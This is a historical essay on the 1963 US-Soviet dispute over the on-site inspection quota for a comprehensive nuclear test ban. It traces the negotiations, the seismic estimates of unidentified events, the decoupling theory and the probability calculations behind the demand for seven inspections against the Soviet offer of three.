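# The 1963 dispute over on-site inspections and the comprehensive nuclear test ban

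## The test ban talks before the argument over numbers

In early 1963 the United States asked the Soviet Union to accept seven inspections a year on its territory to police a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered two or three. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed with Britain on 5 August 1963 left underground tests legal.

That treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. For most of the previous five years, the negotiators had sought a comprehensive test ban, which would also have covered underground tests.

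Fear of radioactive fallout drove public support for a test ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. One of them, the American "Bravo" test of 1954, was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Officials who favoured a ban also wanted to slow the arms race and make it harder for more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. The Americans worried most about China, and the Soviets about West Germany. The US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, opposed a ban because they believed that the country needed further tests to stay ahead and that the Soviet Union might cheat.

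How easily a country could cheat on a test ban depended on where it tested. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris, which the wind carries across borders, and produces sound waves and radio signals that distant instruments can pick up. A government could watch for all but very small tests of this kind with its national means of detection, meaning its own instruments and intelligence, used without access to the other side's territory. Distant instruments can detect a well-sealed underground explosion only by its tremor, and earthquakes produce tremors too. A seismic signal that could have come from either an explosion or an earthquake is called an unidentified event. Only radioactive debris proves that an explosion was nuclear, and the debris from a sealed underground test stays in the ground.

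The negotiators therefore argued about what they could place or send inside each other's countries. A control post was to be a staffed monitoring station on a treaty party's territory, run or supervised internationally. A black box was a sealed, unstaffed, automatic seismic station. American officials were discussing the idea by May 1960, and it became prominent in the autumn of 1962. Both kinds of station would record tremors. An on-site inspection was a visit by a team to the site of a suspicious event to find out whether it was a nuclear explosion. An inspection quota was the maximum number of these visits that a country had to accept in a year or over several years.

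### The Conference of Experts

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. In a *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* of 8 April, Eisenhower (1958) wrote that the timing looked peculiar, since Soviet scientists had just finished a test series of unprecedented intensity. According to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he also offered in that letter to work on the technical problems of policing a halt. Khrushchev accepted a meeting of experts. In another *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), dated 10 June, Eisenhower proposed that the experts start in Geneva on or about 1 July, without commitment on how a test suspension would relate to wider disarmament.

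The Conference of Experts sat from 1 July to 21 August. Drawing on the negotiating record and interviews with participants, Jacobson and Stein (1966) argue in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that the State Department mistakenly treated the conference as purely technical. It sent junior advisers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Nobody told the American scientists how small a test the monitoring system had to detect, or how much risk of cheating their government would tolerate.

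The missing instruction mattered as soon as the scientists began to design a system, because the number of control posts depends on the smallest explosion they must detect. Yevgeny Fedorov, speaking for the Soviet side, proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that detecting nearly all underground explosions down to one kiloton (the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT) would take about 650 posts. William Penney of Britain then offered a design with roughly 170 posts on land and several ships. This system would have trouble telling small explosions from earthquakes.

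James Fisk, who spoke for the Western scientists, suggested a report that set out all three designs with their strengths and limits. Fedorov would sign only a report that recommended one. Fisk asked Washington whether Penney's design was an acceptable risk but could not get an answer. On 11 August the two sides agreed on a system close to Penney's anyway, in effect making a political choice that their governments had not yet made. For the next three years diplomats negotiated on the basis of 170 to 180 posts.

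The experts left on-site inspection until last. The Western scientists wanted any unexplained signal above a given size to trigger a visit automatically. Soviet objections and a shortage of time and data reduced this to a short passage in the report, which said that when the control posts recorded a suspicious event that the international control body could not identify, that body "can send an inspection group" to the site. The experts did not settle who would decide to send one, and they did not propose a limit on visits. They did estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like explosions of about five kilotons, but that estimate was abandoned before the end of the winter.

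On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed treaty negotiations and offered to suspend American tests for a year from their opening. The offer was a compromise within the Committee of Principals, the group of senior officials that settled arms control policy for the president. The State Department wanted to stop testing when talks began, while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to continue until a treaty came into force. To satisfy Defense and the Commission, Eisenhower made any extension depend on a working inspection system and on progress toward other arms control measures. The requirement for progress on other measures lasted only until early 1959. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all carried out more tests during September and October. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the moratorium, which both sides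 later prolonged without a treaty, held for almost three years.

### From a veto to a quota

The Western delegations proposed their first rule for inspections on 16 December 1958. Inspectors would visit every unidentified event that might be an explosion of five kilotons or more, plus a random 20 percent of the smaller ones, so the number of visits would rise and fall with the number of ambiguous earthquakes. Three weeks later the Americans announced that their latest underground tests pointed to far more ambiguous earthquakes than the experts had assumed. Jacobson and Stein estimated that the new data raised the worldwide total from between 20 and 100 inspections a year to more than 1,500. The revision later proved to be partly mistaken, but in January 1959 the Soviet delegation could see only that the expected number of inspections had grown at least fifteenfold since the summer, and it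 refused to discuss the new data.

On 30 January the Soviet Union submitted a list of decisions that would need the agreement of all three nuclear powers. The list included sending out an inspection team and any decision based on the team's findings. For the West this defeated the purpose of inspection, since a government that had cheated could block the search for evidence against itself. Jacobson and Stein think the Soviet Union would probably have demanded the veto anyway, because it guarded access to its territory so closely, and that the new data hardened its position.

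Early in 1959 Fedorov privately suggested the idea that broke this deadlock, an annual quota of inspections. He told the British negotiator David Ormsby-Gore that the Soviet government would find it hard to accept an unlimited number of inspections and easier if it knew the number in advance, and he mentioned figures from about three to more than twenty. Ormsby-Gore reported this to London. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then put the idea to Khrushchev during a visit to the Soviet Union between 21 February and 3 March, with much the same range of figures but without American support. Khrushchev was interested but did not commit himself. Later in March Macmillan explained the quota to Eisenhower, a keen golfer, as a "bisque", a free stroke that a player may take whenever he likes. The side that held the inspections could likewise save them for the events it found most suspicious.

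Eisenhower did not take up Macmillan's quota idea at first. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* of 13 April 1959, he proposed a comprehensive ban if Khrushchev gave up the veto and met some other conditions. Otherwise, they could begin with a ban on tests in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, which would not need automatic on-site inspection. Khrushchev replied on 23 April. He rejected the atmospheric ban because tests elsewhere could still produce new weapons, and he adopted the quota, crediting it to Macmillan. He argued that few inspections would be necessary, since the mere possibility of one would deter cheating. Burr and Montford illustrate this concession with a letter Khrushchev wrote in mid-May, but Eisenhower had already replied to the concession in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* of 5 May 1959, so the April date is correct.

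Tsarapkin, by then the chief Soviet negotiator, explained the details at Geneva from 27 April. If instruments registered an event that met agreed criteria for suspicion, the other side could ask for an inspection and a team would go without a vote. In return, the number of inspections had to be small and could not be a percentage of the unidentified events. In the letter of 5 May, Eisenhower agreed to explore the idea, but he wanted the number to stand "in appropriate relationship to scientific facts and detection capabilities."

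So the two governments had both accepted a quota but meant different things by it. The Soviet side saw it as a political concession, a fixed amount of foreign access that it would tolerate in exchange for giving up the veto. The Americans saw it as a sample of the unidentified events, which should grow if there turned out to be more of them. Within the American government, John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the Committee of Principals that the question was technical and that experts should decide it, while the State Department called it political. The State Department had the better case on how large a chance of missing a test to accept, because seismologists could work out only what a given number of visits would catch.

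### Twenty against three

The Americans were the first to propose a figure. On 11 February 1960 they offered to ban the tests they thought they could monitor, including underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, equivalent to roughly 20 kilotons. Inspectors would visit 30 percent of the unidentified events, or 20 percent of all located events if the two sides could not agree on what counted as suspicious. Either formula would have meant about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

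The Soviet reply of 19 March was more forthcoming than many in Washington had expected. The Soviet Union offered to accept the magnitude limit if everybody also refrained from smaller underground tests while scientists worked on detecting them. Ten days later Eisenhower and Macmillan agreed to a voluntary moratorium on these smaller tests, for a period still to be negotiated. Jacobson and Stein judged that the framework of a treaty existed by 12 May.

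It did not specify a number of inspections. Khrushchev would discuss the number only with the other heads of government, who were due to meet in Paris on 16 May. But Senator Clinton Anderson told the US Senate in March that Soviet delegates had mentioned two or three a year in conversation. Senator Hubert Humphrey, one of the strongest supporters of a ban, thought twenty to thirty were necessary.

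The heads of government never got to it. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Soviet territory, and the summit collapsed. The incident could hardly have come at a worse moment for a proposal to let Western observers into the country. The Geneva talks went on, and on 26 July 1960 the Soviet delegation at last named its figure, which was three. (A 1963 chronology in TIME places this offer in August, but both Jacobson and Stein and a CIA summary from that August, which Burr and Montford describe, put it in July.)

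Macmillan believed that a treaty had been within reach in 1960. He told Eisenhower's successor, John F. Kennedy, that American insistence on a "wantonly large number of on-site inspections" was to blame, and he traced this to an obsession with the "big hole". This was the theory of decoupling, in which a tester weakens the seismic signal by firing the bomb in a large underground cavity. His complaint leaves out the moratorium on small tests, which the two sides would still have had to settle after agreeing on a number of inspections. The Soviet side wanted it to run for four or five years and not lapse automatically afterwards, while the Western governments wanted a shorter period and freedom to decide what to do when it ended.

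### Renewed testing and the two Western drafts

In the spring of 1961, under Kennedy, the Western negotiators slightly reduced their demands. They offered to accept as few as twelve inspections a year, depending on the number of unidentified events, and 19 control posts in the Soviet Union instead of 22. The Soviet delegation now wanted three administrators instead of one to head the control system, and Khrushchev said that the Western plan would subject Soviet defence to the will of a third party, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

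On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. Kennedy and Macmillan responded on 3 September by offering to ban atmospheric tests without international controls. The Soviet tests continued, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume. Khrushchev turned the offer down.

When the Geneva conference reconvened on 28 November 1961, the Soviet Union no longer offered the three inspections. It proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and a moratorium on underground tests, all to be monitored by national means of detection. Tsarapkin refused both control posts and on-site inspections, arguing that disarmament had to come before inspection. According to TIME, the Soviets complained that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". The conference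 broke up in January 1962 after 353 meetings.

From March 1962 the talks continued in the new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which included eight countries outside both alliances. In April the United States resumed testing in the atmosphere. The four countries that then had nuclear weapons carried out a record 178 tests that year, according to Kimball and Boese (2003) in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

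On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties. The first, a comprehensive ban, replaced internationally staffed control posts with stations that each country would run itself under international observation, and it allowed inspection teams made up entirely of people from non-aligned countries. Inspections remained compulsory. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would each accept the same annual quota, and the other side would choose which events to inspect. The draft left the number blank, but the British delegate Joseph Godber said that it would be "a double handful at most". A number that low was possible because new research had reduced the American estimate of unidentified events in the Soviet Union.

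The second draft covered only tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the water, and provided for no international inspection. Washington had prepared it as a fallback. The Western delegates submitted it on the same day as the comprehensive draft because Soviet delegates had already dismissed the outline of the comprehensive draft and the eight non-aligned members had grown more receptive to a partial ban. The Western delegates ruled out combining it with another moratorium on underground tests because of how the last one had ended.

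The Soviet delegation immediately rejected both drafts. It said that national instruments were good enough to police an underground ban and that the West wanted inspections to locate military targets. By then Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, had concluded that there was no use haggling over the number of inspections with a government that kept saying it would accept none.

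## Counting the underground events that could not be identified

American officials derived their inspection quota, the number that the Western governments left blank in August 1962, from an estimate of how many unidentified events would occur in the Soviet Union each year. That estimate rose at least tenfold in the winter of 1958–59 and fell by a factor of two or three in 1962. In early 1963 officials in Washington were still using several versions of it.

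### How seismologists told explosions from earthquakes

Underground explosions and earthquakes both produce P-waves, pulses of compression that travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. P-waves are the fastest seismic waves, and if enough stations record their arrival times, seismologists can work out where they started. But first they have to decide which signals at different stations came from the same event.

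The American Rainier test of September 1957, the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion, showed how hard it was to identify underground events. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that no instrument more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away had detected the 1.7-kiloton explosion. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan instrument registered many signals of about that size within 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves as large as Rainier's.

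The experts of 1958 relied on the direction in which the ground first moved to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. A clear downward movement therefore pointed to an earthquake. Upward movements at every station did not prove an explosion, because noise might have hidden a downward movement or there might have been no station in the right place to record it. The experts wanted strong signals at five or more stations, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article for American intelligence officers. The Western scientists refused to rely on existing Soviet stations, since an operator could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.

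Depth and location also helped to identify earthquakes. Nobody could bury a bomb tens of kilometres down, so a deep event had to be an earthquake. In February 1960 the Soviet delegation proposed to exempt from inspection events more than 60 kilometres deep, events under the ocean that produced no sound waves in the water, and events that seismologists could show within 48 hours to be the foreshock or aftershock of an earthquake. Many shallow earthquakes on land would still not have been exempt.

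These methods could only rule explosions out. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* reported in 1961, on behalf of a panel of American experts, that nobody knew how to identify an underground nuclear explosion from its seismic signals alone. The number of unidentified events therefore rose with the number of earthquakes and fell as the network improved. It also depended on the size of the smallest explosion that monitoring under the treaty was meant to detect.

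### Converting kilotons into magnitudes

To compare explosions with earthquakes, seismologists had to convert yields into magnitudes. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means waves ten times as large. In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, was apparently using this formula, in which m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

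A five-kiloton explosion would then have a magnitude of about 4.4, and the magnitude 4.75 limit that the Americans proposed in 1960 would correspond to about 19 kilotons.

The formula came from explosions in Nevada tuff, a rock made of compacted volcanic ash. An explosion of the same yield produces a signal about twice as large in granite and about one-seventh as large in alluvium, which is loose sediment. In February 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the heads of the US armed services, equated magnitude 4.0 with one kiloton in granite, two in tuff and 11 to 22 in alluvium. The weaker signal would make a test in alluvium harder to detect, but the ground above the explosion would probably sink, and aircraft might spot the hollow.

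Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. According to the corrected figures of 1962, the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and about 170 above magnitude 4.0. If a five-kiloton explosion produces a weaker signal than seismologists had thought, they have to compare it with smaller earthquakes. A small change in the conversion from yield to magnitude could therefore greatly change the number of suspicious events.

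### Hardtack II and the overcount

The Conference of Experts expected its 170 or so control posts to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, which would leave 20 to 100 events a year unidentified. Scoville thought this was good enough. He argued that no violator could feel safe if inspectors visited the sites of the unidentified events and of a random selection of smaller ones. But the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier.

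In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States fired eight more underground explosions in Nevada as part of a series called Hardtack II. Only two of them, Blanca (19 kilotons) and Logan (five kilotons), produced enough seismic data to test the experts' conclusions. As a result, American seismologists lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, because the seven best stations near the test had recorded unusually strong signals. They also decided that the first motion had to be at least three times as large as the background noise, instead of twice as large, to be reliable. The first change meant that more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given yield, and the second meant that seismologists could rule out fewer of those earthquakes.

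James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, told Tsarapkin in January 1959 that the agreed network would probably reach 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons. Romney then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

The data behind these figures were thin. The seismologists gave both of their magnitudes for Rainier a margin of error of 0.4 either way, about twice the size of the correction. When the Soviet scientists finally discussed the data late in 1959, they made a minor objection, that the instruments were not the model the experts had recommended, and some stronger ones. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Blanca and Logan had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. Some of those stations lay in the "shadow zone", roughly 1,000 to 2,000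 kilometres from an explosion, where a layer deep in the Earth scatters the waves and weakens the signal. The Americans included the shadow-zone readings in their averages, which made the explosions look smaller, but the Soviet scientists wanted to exclude those readings.

The largest mistake was overestimating the number of earthquakes. American analysts extrapolated from earthquake records for 1932 and 1936 to estimate that the Soviet Union had 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4.0. Better data later reduced these figures to the 40 and 170 given above. Romney also overestimated the worldwide number, assuming about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or greater, while Richards and Zavales put it at about 7,500. They also think the proposed network could have detected smaller events than he estimated. He was right, however, to doubt first motion.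 Seismologists found with experience that they often could not tell which way the ground had moved first, and they developed a better method, based on a different kind of wave, too late for these negotiations.

An outside seismologist with access to the Air Force's work might have caught the mistake early. Soviet scientists had challenged the numbers, and even some Air Force scientists had doubts, but Burr and Montford explain that the work was so highly classified that nobody re-evaluated it for several years.

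Meanwhile, the mistaken figures shaped policy. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told the president that inspectors would have to visit the site of every Soviet event equivalent to half a kiloton or more, about 1,715 a year. Otherwise they would have a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests", and over the following months he began to favour a limited agreement.

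The same mistake probably inflated the American demand of February 1960. The Americans wanted twenty inspections, which was 20 percent of the supposed 100 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75. Twenty percent of the corrected figure of 40 would have been eight, much closer to the three that the Soviet Union offered that July.

Even with a correct number of earthquakes, the number of unidentified events would have depended on where the control posts stood. Fisk's panel estimated in March 1961 that the planned network, with 21 posts spread across the Soviet Union, would leave 30 to 60 Soviet events a year unidentified above magnitude 4.75, and 130 to 180 above magnitude 4.35 (about five kilotons). If most of the posts moved to the areas with the most earthquakes, such as Kamchatka, Sakhalin and the Pamirs, these ranges would fall to 14–18 and 46–60. The panel warned that these figures might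 be wrong by at least a factor of two in either direction, and that the number of earthquakes could also double or halve from one year to the next. Estimates this uncertain could hardly justify insisting on an exact number of inspections.

### The Vela results

The correction came from research that the Hardtack II dispute had prompted. In March 1959 a panel of scientists under Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years on research explosions. Until then American seismology had received about $0.7 million a year. The Defense Department took up the recommendation in Project Vela, which included a worldwide network of about 125 stations with standard instruments.

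By the summer of 1962 Vela had made seismologists more confident that they could detect tests from a distance. Several of the new stations picked up a French underground test in Algeria on 1 May. Seismometers in deep boreholes, away from surface noise, were five to ten times as sensitive as before. The lower Soviet counts came from newer earthquake records.

In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome in salt in New Mexico. Scientists had expected salt to weaken the signal, but Gnome's was significantly larger than that of the five-kiloton Logan, and stations in Japan and Sweden detected it. Seismologists, however, placed the explosion about 130 kilometres down, when its real depth was about 350 metres. They also got its position wrong, so the real site fell outside the 200 square kilometres that inspectors could have searched under the Soviet proposal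 of 1960. Under that proposal, Gnome would have counted as an earthquake. Seismologists could correct for differences in the Earth's crust only where they had already measured them, and they had made few such measurements in the Soviet Union.

The Defense Department published preliminary Vela results on 7 July 1962. According to *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, the British, who were negotiating alongside the Americans, had first heard of the new data only early that month. A week after publication, Arthur Dean, by then the chief American negotiator, landed in Geneva and reportedly told journalists that the findings might make international stations inside the Soviet Union unnecessary. The Office of the Historian records that Washington corrected him the same day. The official position was that the results were promising but that the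 United States had not decided to give up the control posts or reduce the number of inspections. The Soviet government concluded that the West no longer needed control posts or inspections.

By August 1962 the Americans expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union. But earlier that year they had dropped the idea of a treaty that allowed tests below that magnitude. A comprehensive ban had to cover small explosions, so officials now counted events down to magnitude 4.0, roughly the limit of what their instruments could detect, and the total went up again.

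### The counts of early 1963

In February 1963 the Air Force's monitoring unit estimated that a national network would detect about 170 shallow events a year in the Soviet Union. First motion would show that 20 of these were earthquakes. Half of the other 150 would show signs of having occurred too deep to be explosions, though some of these signs would be unreliable. The remaining 75 would show nothing to suggest a natural cause. Witnesses gave Congress the same breakdown in public the next month, according to *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter*.

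William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which drafted the American negotiating position, used a much lower figure. On 6 February he told John McCone, who now headed the CIA, to expect 40 or 50 "unidentified and suspect" events a year, and added that American intelligence could rule out perhaps half of them. McCone's record of the meeting, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), does not explain how Foster arrived at 40 or 50. He may have started from the 75 events without signs of a natural cause and subtracted those that black boxes would identify. Witnesses told Congress that the boxes would improve identification by 15 to 60 percent, which would leave 30 to 64 of the 75.

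| What the figure counts | Events a year | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| All shallow Soviet events that the network would detect | 170 | Air Force analysts |
| Events that first motion does not show to be earthquakes | 150 | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Events with no seismic sign of a natural cause | 75 | Witnesses before Congress |
| "Unidentified and suspect" events | 40–50 | Foster |
| Events still suspect if intelligence rules out half | 20–25 | Foster |

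Foster and the Joint Chiefs disagreed about which events to count as suspicious, not about how many earthquakes there were. The Chiefs counted every event that might conceivably be a test, while Foster counted only those that a well-informed government would still have reason to suspect. ACDA argued that an event was less suspicious if it happened in a very remote place or under deep water. The Chiefs answered that ACDA was assuming the Soviet Union was not trying to cheat. They wrote that if the United States treated Arctic events as harmless because testing there was difficult, it would be inviting the Soviet Union to test there.

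This is a good objection to exempting whole regions, but a weaker reason to treat all 150 events as equally suspicious, because the Americans could rank events by suspicion without revealing their method or promising to ignore the lowest-ranked ones. Foster's figure also had a weakness, because he relied heavily on intercepted communications to rule events out, and McCone pointed out that the Soviet Union could end the interceptions by using land lines.

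Secrecy was still a problem because the best American seismic data came from a classified network, and some host countries did not publicly acknowledge its stations or their purpose. ACDA wanted the United States to base each inspection request on seismic data that it would submit to an international commission. The Joint Chiefs objected that an unclassified network of the same quality would take 30 months to build. They wanted the right to demand an inspection without proving where the event had happened, so that the United States could act on secret intelligence. The Soviet government would then have had to admit inspectors on evidence it could not examine, four years after the Americans had presented it with secret earthquake estimates that turned out to be wrong.

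The late correction also hurt the administration at home. By March 1963 it was asking for seven inspections and citing the new seismology as the reason. Senator Thomas Dodd did not believe that explanation. In a letter reprinted in the F.A.S. Newsletter, he called the smaller demand the result of five years of "retreats and concessions" and claimed that methods of deception had improved faster than methods of detection. Dodd would probably have opposed the treaty anyway. But the administration had to defend seven inspections as sufficient after asking for as many as twenty in 1961, and part of the reduction came from correcting the government's mistake.

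### Tests below the threshold and decoupling

Dodd also complained that the United States could not detect underground tests below several kilotons. More inspections would not have solved this problem, because the network has to detect and locate a signal before inspectors know where to go. An explosion below the detection threshold, the smallest signal that the network can reliably pick up, is never included in the count of unidentified events.

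The Joint Chiefs considered this a serious gap. They cited a consensus in the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission that a country could study most of the important scientific principles of nuclear weapons in tests below three kilotons, including those used to design small battlefield weapons and the fission bombs that set off hydrogen bombs. They argued that a ban on undetectable tests would amount to an "unpoliced moratorium", so the treaty should permit them. Foster conceded that the Soviet Union could probably get away with one small test or perhaps a few, but his staff believed that a series long enough to be useful would be discovered.

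Much larger tests could escape detection if they were decoupled, meaning set off in a large underground cavity. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out the theory early in 1959. An ordinary underground explosion crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less of the energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Using that factor, Fisk's panel estimated that a network able to locate ordinary explosions of about one kiloton could miss decoupled ones of 180 kilotons or more. The panel noted that it had not considered the cost or feasibility of digging the cavity.

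Others expected a smaller effect. Berkner's panel thought a tester could probably make an explosion look one-tenth of its real size. In March 1960 American scientists set off chemical explosions in cavities, and the results supported Latter's theory but suggested a factor below 300. The Joint Chiefs' figures for 1963, which put the threshold for decoupled tests at 50 to 100 kilotons, imply a factor of 25 to 100 compared with ordinary tests in tuff or granite. Romney told Congress a month later that the factor could be 200.

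Digging the cavity would have been a large project. Robert Bacher, a physicist who reported to the Committee of Principals in July 1959, estimated that a ten-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, at a cost of $2 million to $4 million. In September 1962 the Americans planned a cavity for a test of just 100 tons, and expected the work to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign of how hard a decoupled test would be, even for a country that did not have to keep it secret.

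The theory also soured the negotiations. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, presented it with Latter at Geneva in late 1959. He recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned", because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown that it would work in practice.

If muffling explosions worked, it strengthened the Joint Chiefs' case for leaving small tests out of the treaty. It did much less to justify holding out for seven inspections instead of three. A partly muffled explosion might still appear among the many small events on the list, but inspectors would have had no site to visit if the explosion fell below the detection threshold.

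## Calculating how many inspections would be enough

Even an agreed count of unidentified events would not have settled how many of them inspectors needed to visit. Until late 1962 the Americans used a simple ratio of one inspection for every five events. In February 1963 officials in Washington estimated the chance that a given number of inspections would expose a secret test, and some of the results were very low.

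### One inspection for every five events

Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, described explaining the ratio to Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, the previous November. Soviet scientists had claimed that no more than 60 unidentified events a year occurred in the Soviet Union, while American scientists thought there were many more. If the Soviet scientists were right, the United States would accept twelve inspections. It would want one more for every five events above 60, up to twenty at 100 events. Dean had first proposed this sliding scale at Geneva on 29 May 1961.

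A ratio is useful because it keeps each hidden test's chance of inspection the same from year to year. Suppose that a country hides tests among its earthquakes and that inspectors pick events at random. If they visit a fifth of the events, each test has a 20 percent chance of a visit, however many earthquakes happen that year. With five hidden tests, the chance that inspectors visit at least one is about 67 percent. Under a fixed quota, each test would be half as likely to get a visit in a year with twice as many events. But seismology gives no reason to choose one in five over one in ten.

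The Americans were also unclear about whether they wanted to inspect a fifth of all located events or a fifth of the unidentified ones. Dean's letter refers to unidentified events, but Jacobson and Stein describe the 1961 scale as counting every located event of magnitude 4.75 or above. In February 1960 the Americans had treated 20 percent of located events and 30 percent of unidentified ones as roughly the same number, about twenty. That implies about 100 located events and 67 unidentified ones, so a fifth would mean about 20 inspections if all located events counted, but only about 13 if just the unidentified ones did.

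The Romanian delegate at Geneva, Macovescu, noticed the inconsistency. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963), the American delegate Charles Stelle had said that the American figures related to doubtful events, not to the total number of earthquakes. Macovescu replied by reading Foster's summer 1962 testimony to Congress. Foster had linked the demand for twelve to twenty inspections to an estimate of about 100 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75, whether or not anyone could identify them.

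By early 1963 the 20 percent ratio could justify anywhere from four to thirty inspections, depending on which events were counted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered 150 events suspicious, which would have required thirty inspections. Counting only the 75 events with no sign of a natural cause would have reduced the number to fifteen. Foster's count of 40 to 50 events gave eight to ten inspections, or four or five if intelligence ruled out half of the events. The Joint Chiefs complained that they had never approved fewer than twelve to twenty, a range they had based on the same ratio but that no longer matched their own count. Dean had told Kuznetsov that new research might bring the number down to eight to ten. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, assumed about 60 suspicious events, which would have meant twelve inspections, but he thought that six, or eight to ten, would be enough.

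### The four probabilities

On 15 February 1963 McNamara told a group of technical experts that the government had to consider four probabilities before it could judge its ability to catch a secret test. Colonel Smith, in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, set them out for General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs:

- the monitoring system detects the test;
- the inspecting side selects the test from among the other events;
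- the area chosen for the inspection contains the test site;
- the team finds the test if the site is in that area.

The chance of exposing a single test is the product of all four probabilities. If each were 50 percent, the chance of exposure would be about 6 percent.

The quota does not affect the chance of detection. At a White House meeting on 18 February, Kennedy asked how big a test the Soviet Union could carry out undetected. McCone's notes, in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), suggest that Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of ACDA, said 30 kilotons. McNamara and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said 10 to 20. These figures make most sense for tests in loose sediment.

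When the two governments argued over the number of inspections, they were really arguing about the chance of selection. That chance depends directly on the quota, and also on how many innocent events are on the list, how many tests the cheating country carries out, and whether the inspecting side can tell which events are more suspicious.

Even a team sent to inspect a real test could search the wrong area. The Air Force's analysts estimated that an area of 700 square kilometres had a two-thirds chance of containing the site if well-distributed stations had located the event. The Joint Chiefs concluded that the smaller area ACDA was proposing would miss more than half of the real test sites.

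Nobody had a good estimate of the chance that a team in the right area would find proof of a test. According to Jacobson and Stein, the scientists working on inspection told Congress in March 1963 that there was some chance of success but that they could not estimate it. They admitted that a careful tester could probably leave no proof. They had never tried their methods in a field exercise, partly because they thought the methods were not advanced enough. ACDA also doubted that an exercise in the United States would be useful, because space for tests was limited and it would be hard to keep a test secret from the inspectors.

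After the meeting with McNamara, a Defense Department official named Barber set out to estimate all four probabilities but gave up, explaining that success in the field would depend on Soviet willingness to help as well as on the inspection procedures. He still concluded that six to eight inspections a year would be satisfactory, because "we want a few good inspections, not a lot of clumsy ones."

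### Colonel Smith's estimate

Smith used the data in Barber's paper to finish the calculation. He found a 1 in 100 chance of discovering a violation with five inspections a year and fairly conservative assumptions, and a 3 in 100 chance with six inspections and fairly liberal assumptions. He thought neither figure would convince the American public, and that the government would have to change either its data or its criteria for inspection.

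According to Smith, ACDA had brought this on itself. Its statisticians had started to discuss probabilities to show that random selection gave an acceptable chance of catching a violation, which made a very thorough detection system less important. Other officials then made the same kind of calculation and concluded that the whole system looked unsound.

Smith changed his assumptions along with the number of inspections, so his two figures do not mean that a sixth inspection would triple the chance of success. He put the calculation on a separate sheet, and the memorandum omits the number of tests he assumed and the values he gave the four probabilities. One combination that would produce 1 in 100 is a single test among 60 events, with an even chance that the search area contains the site and a one-in-four chance that the team then finds proof. If the Soviet Union carried out five tests,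 the same assumptions would give about 5 in 100. Smith may therefore have calculated the chance of catching a single test, while ACDA was promising only to catch one of a series.

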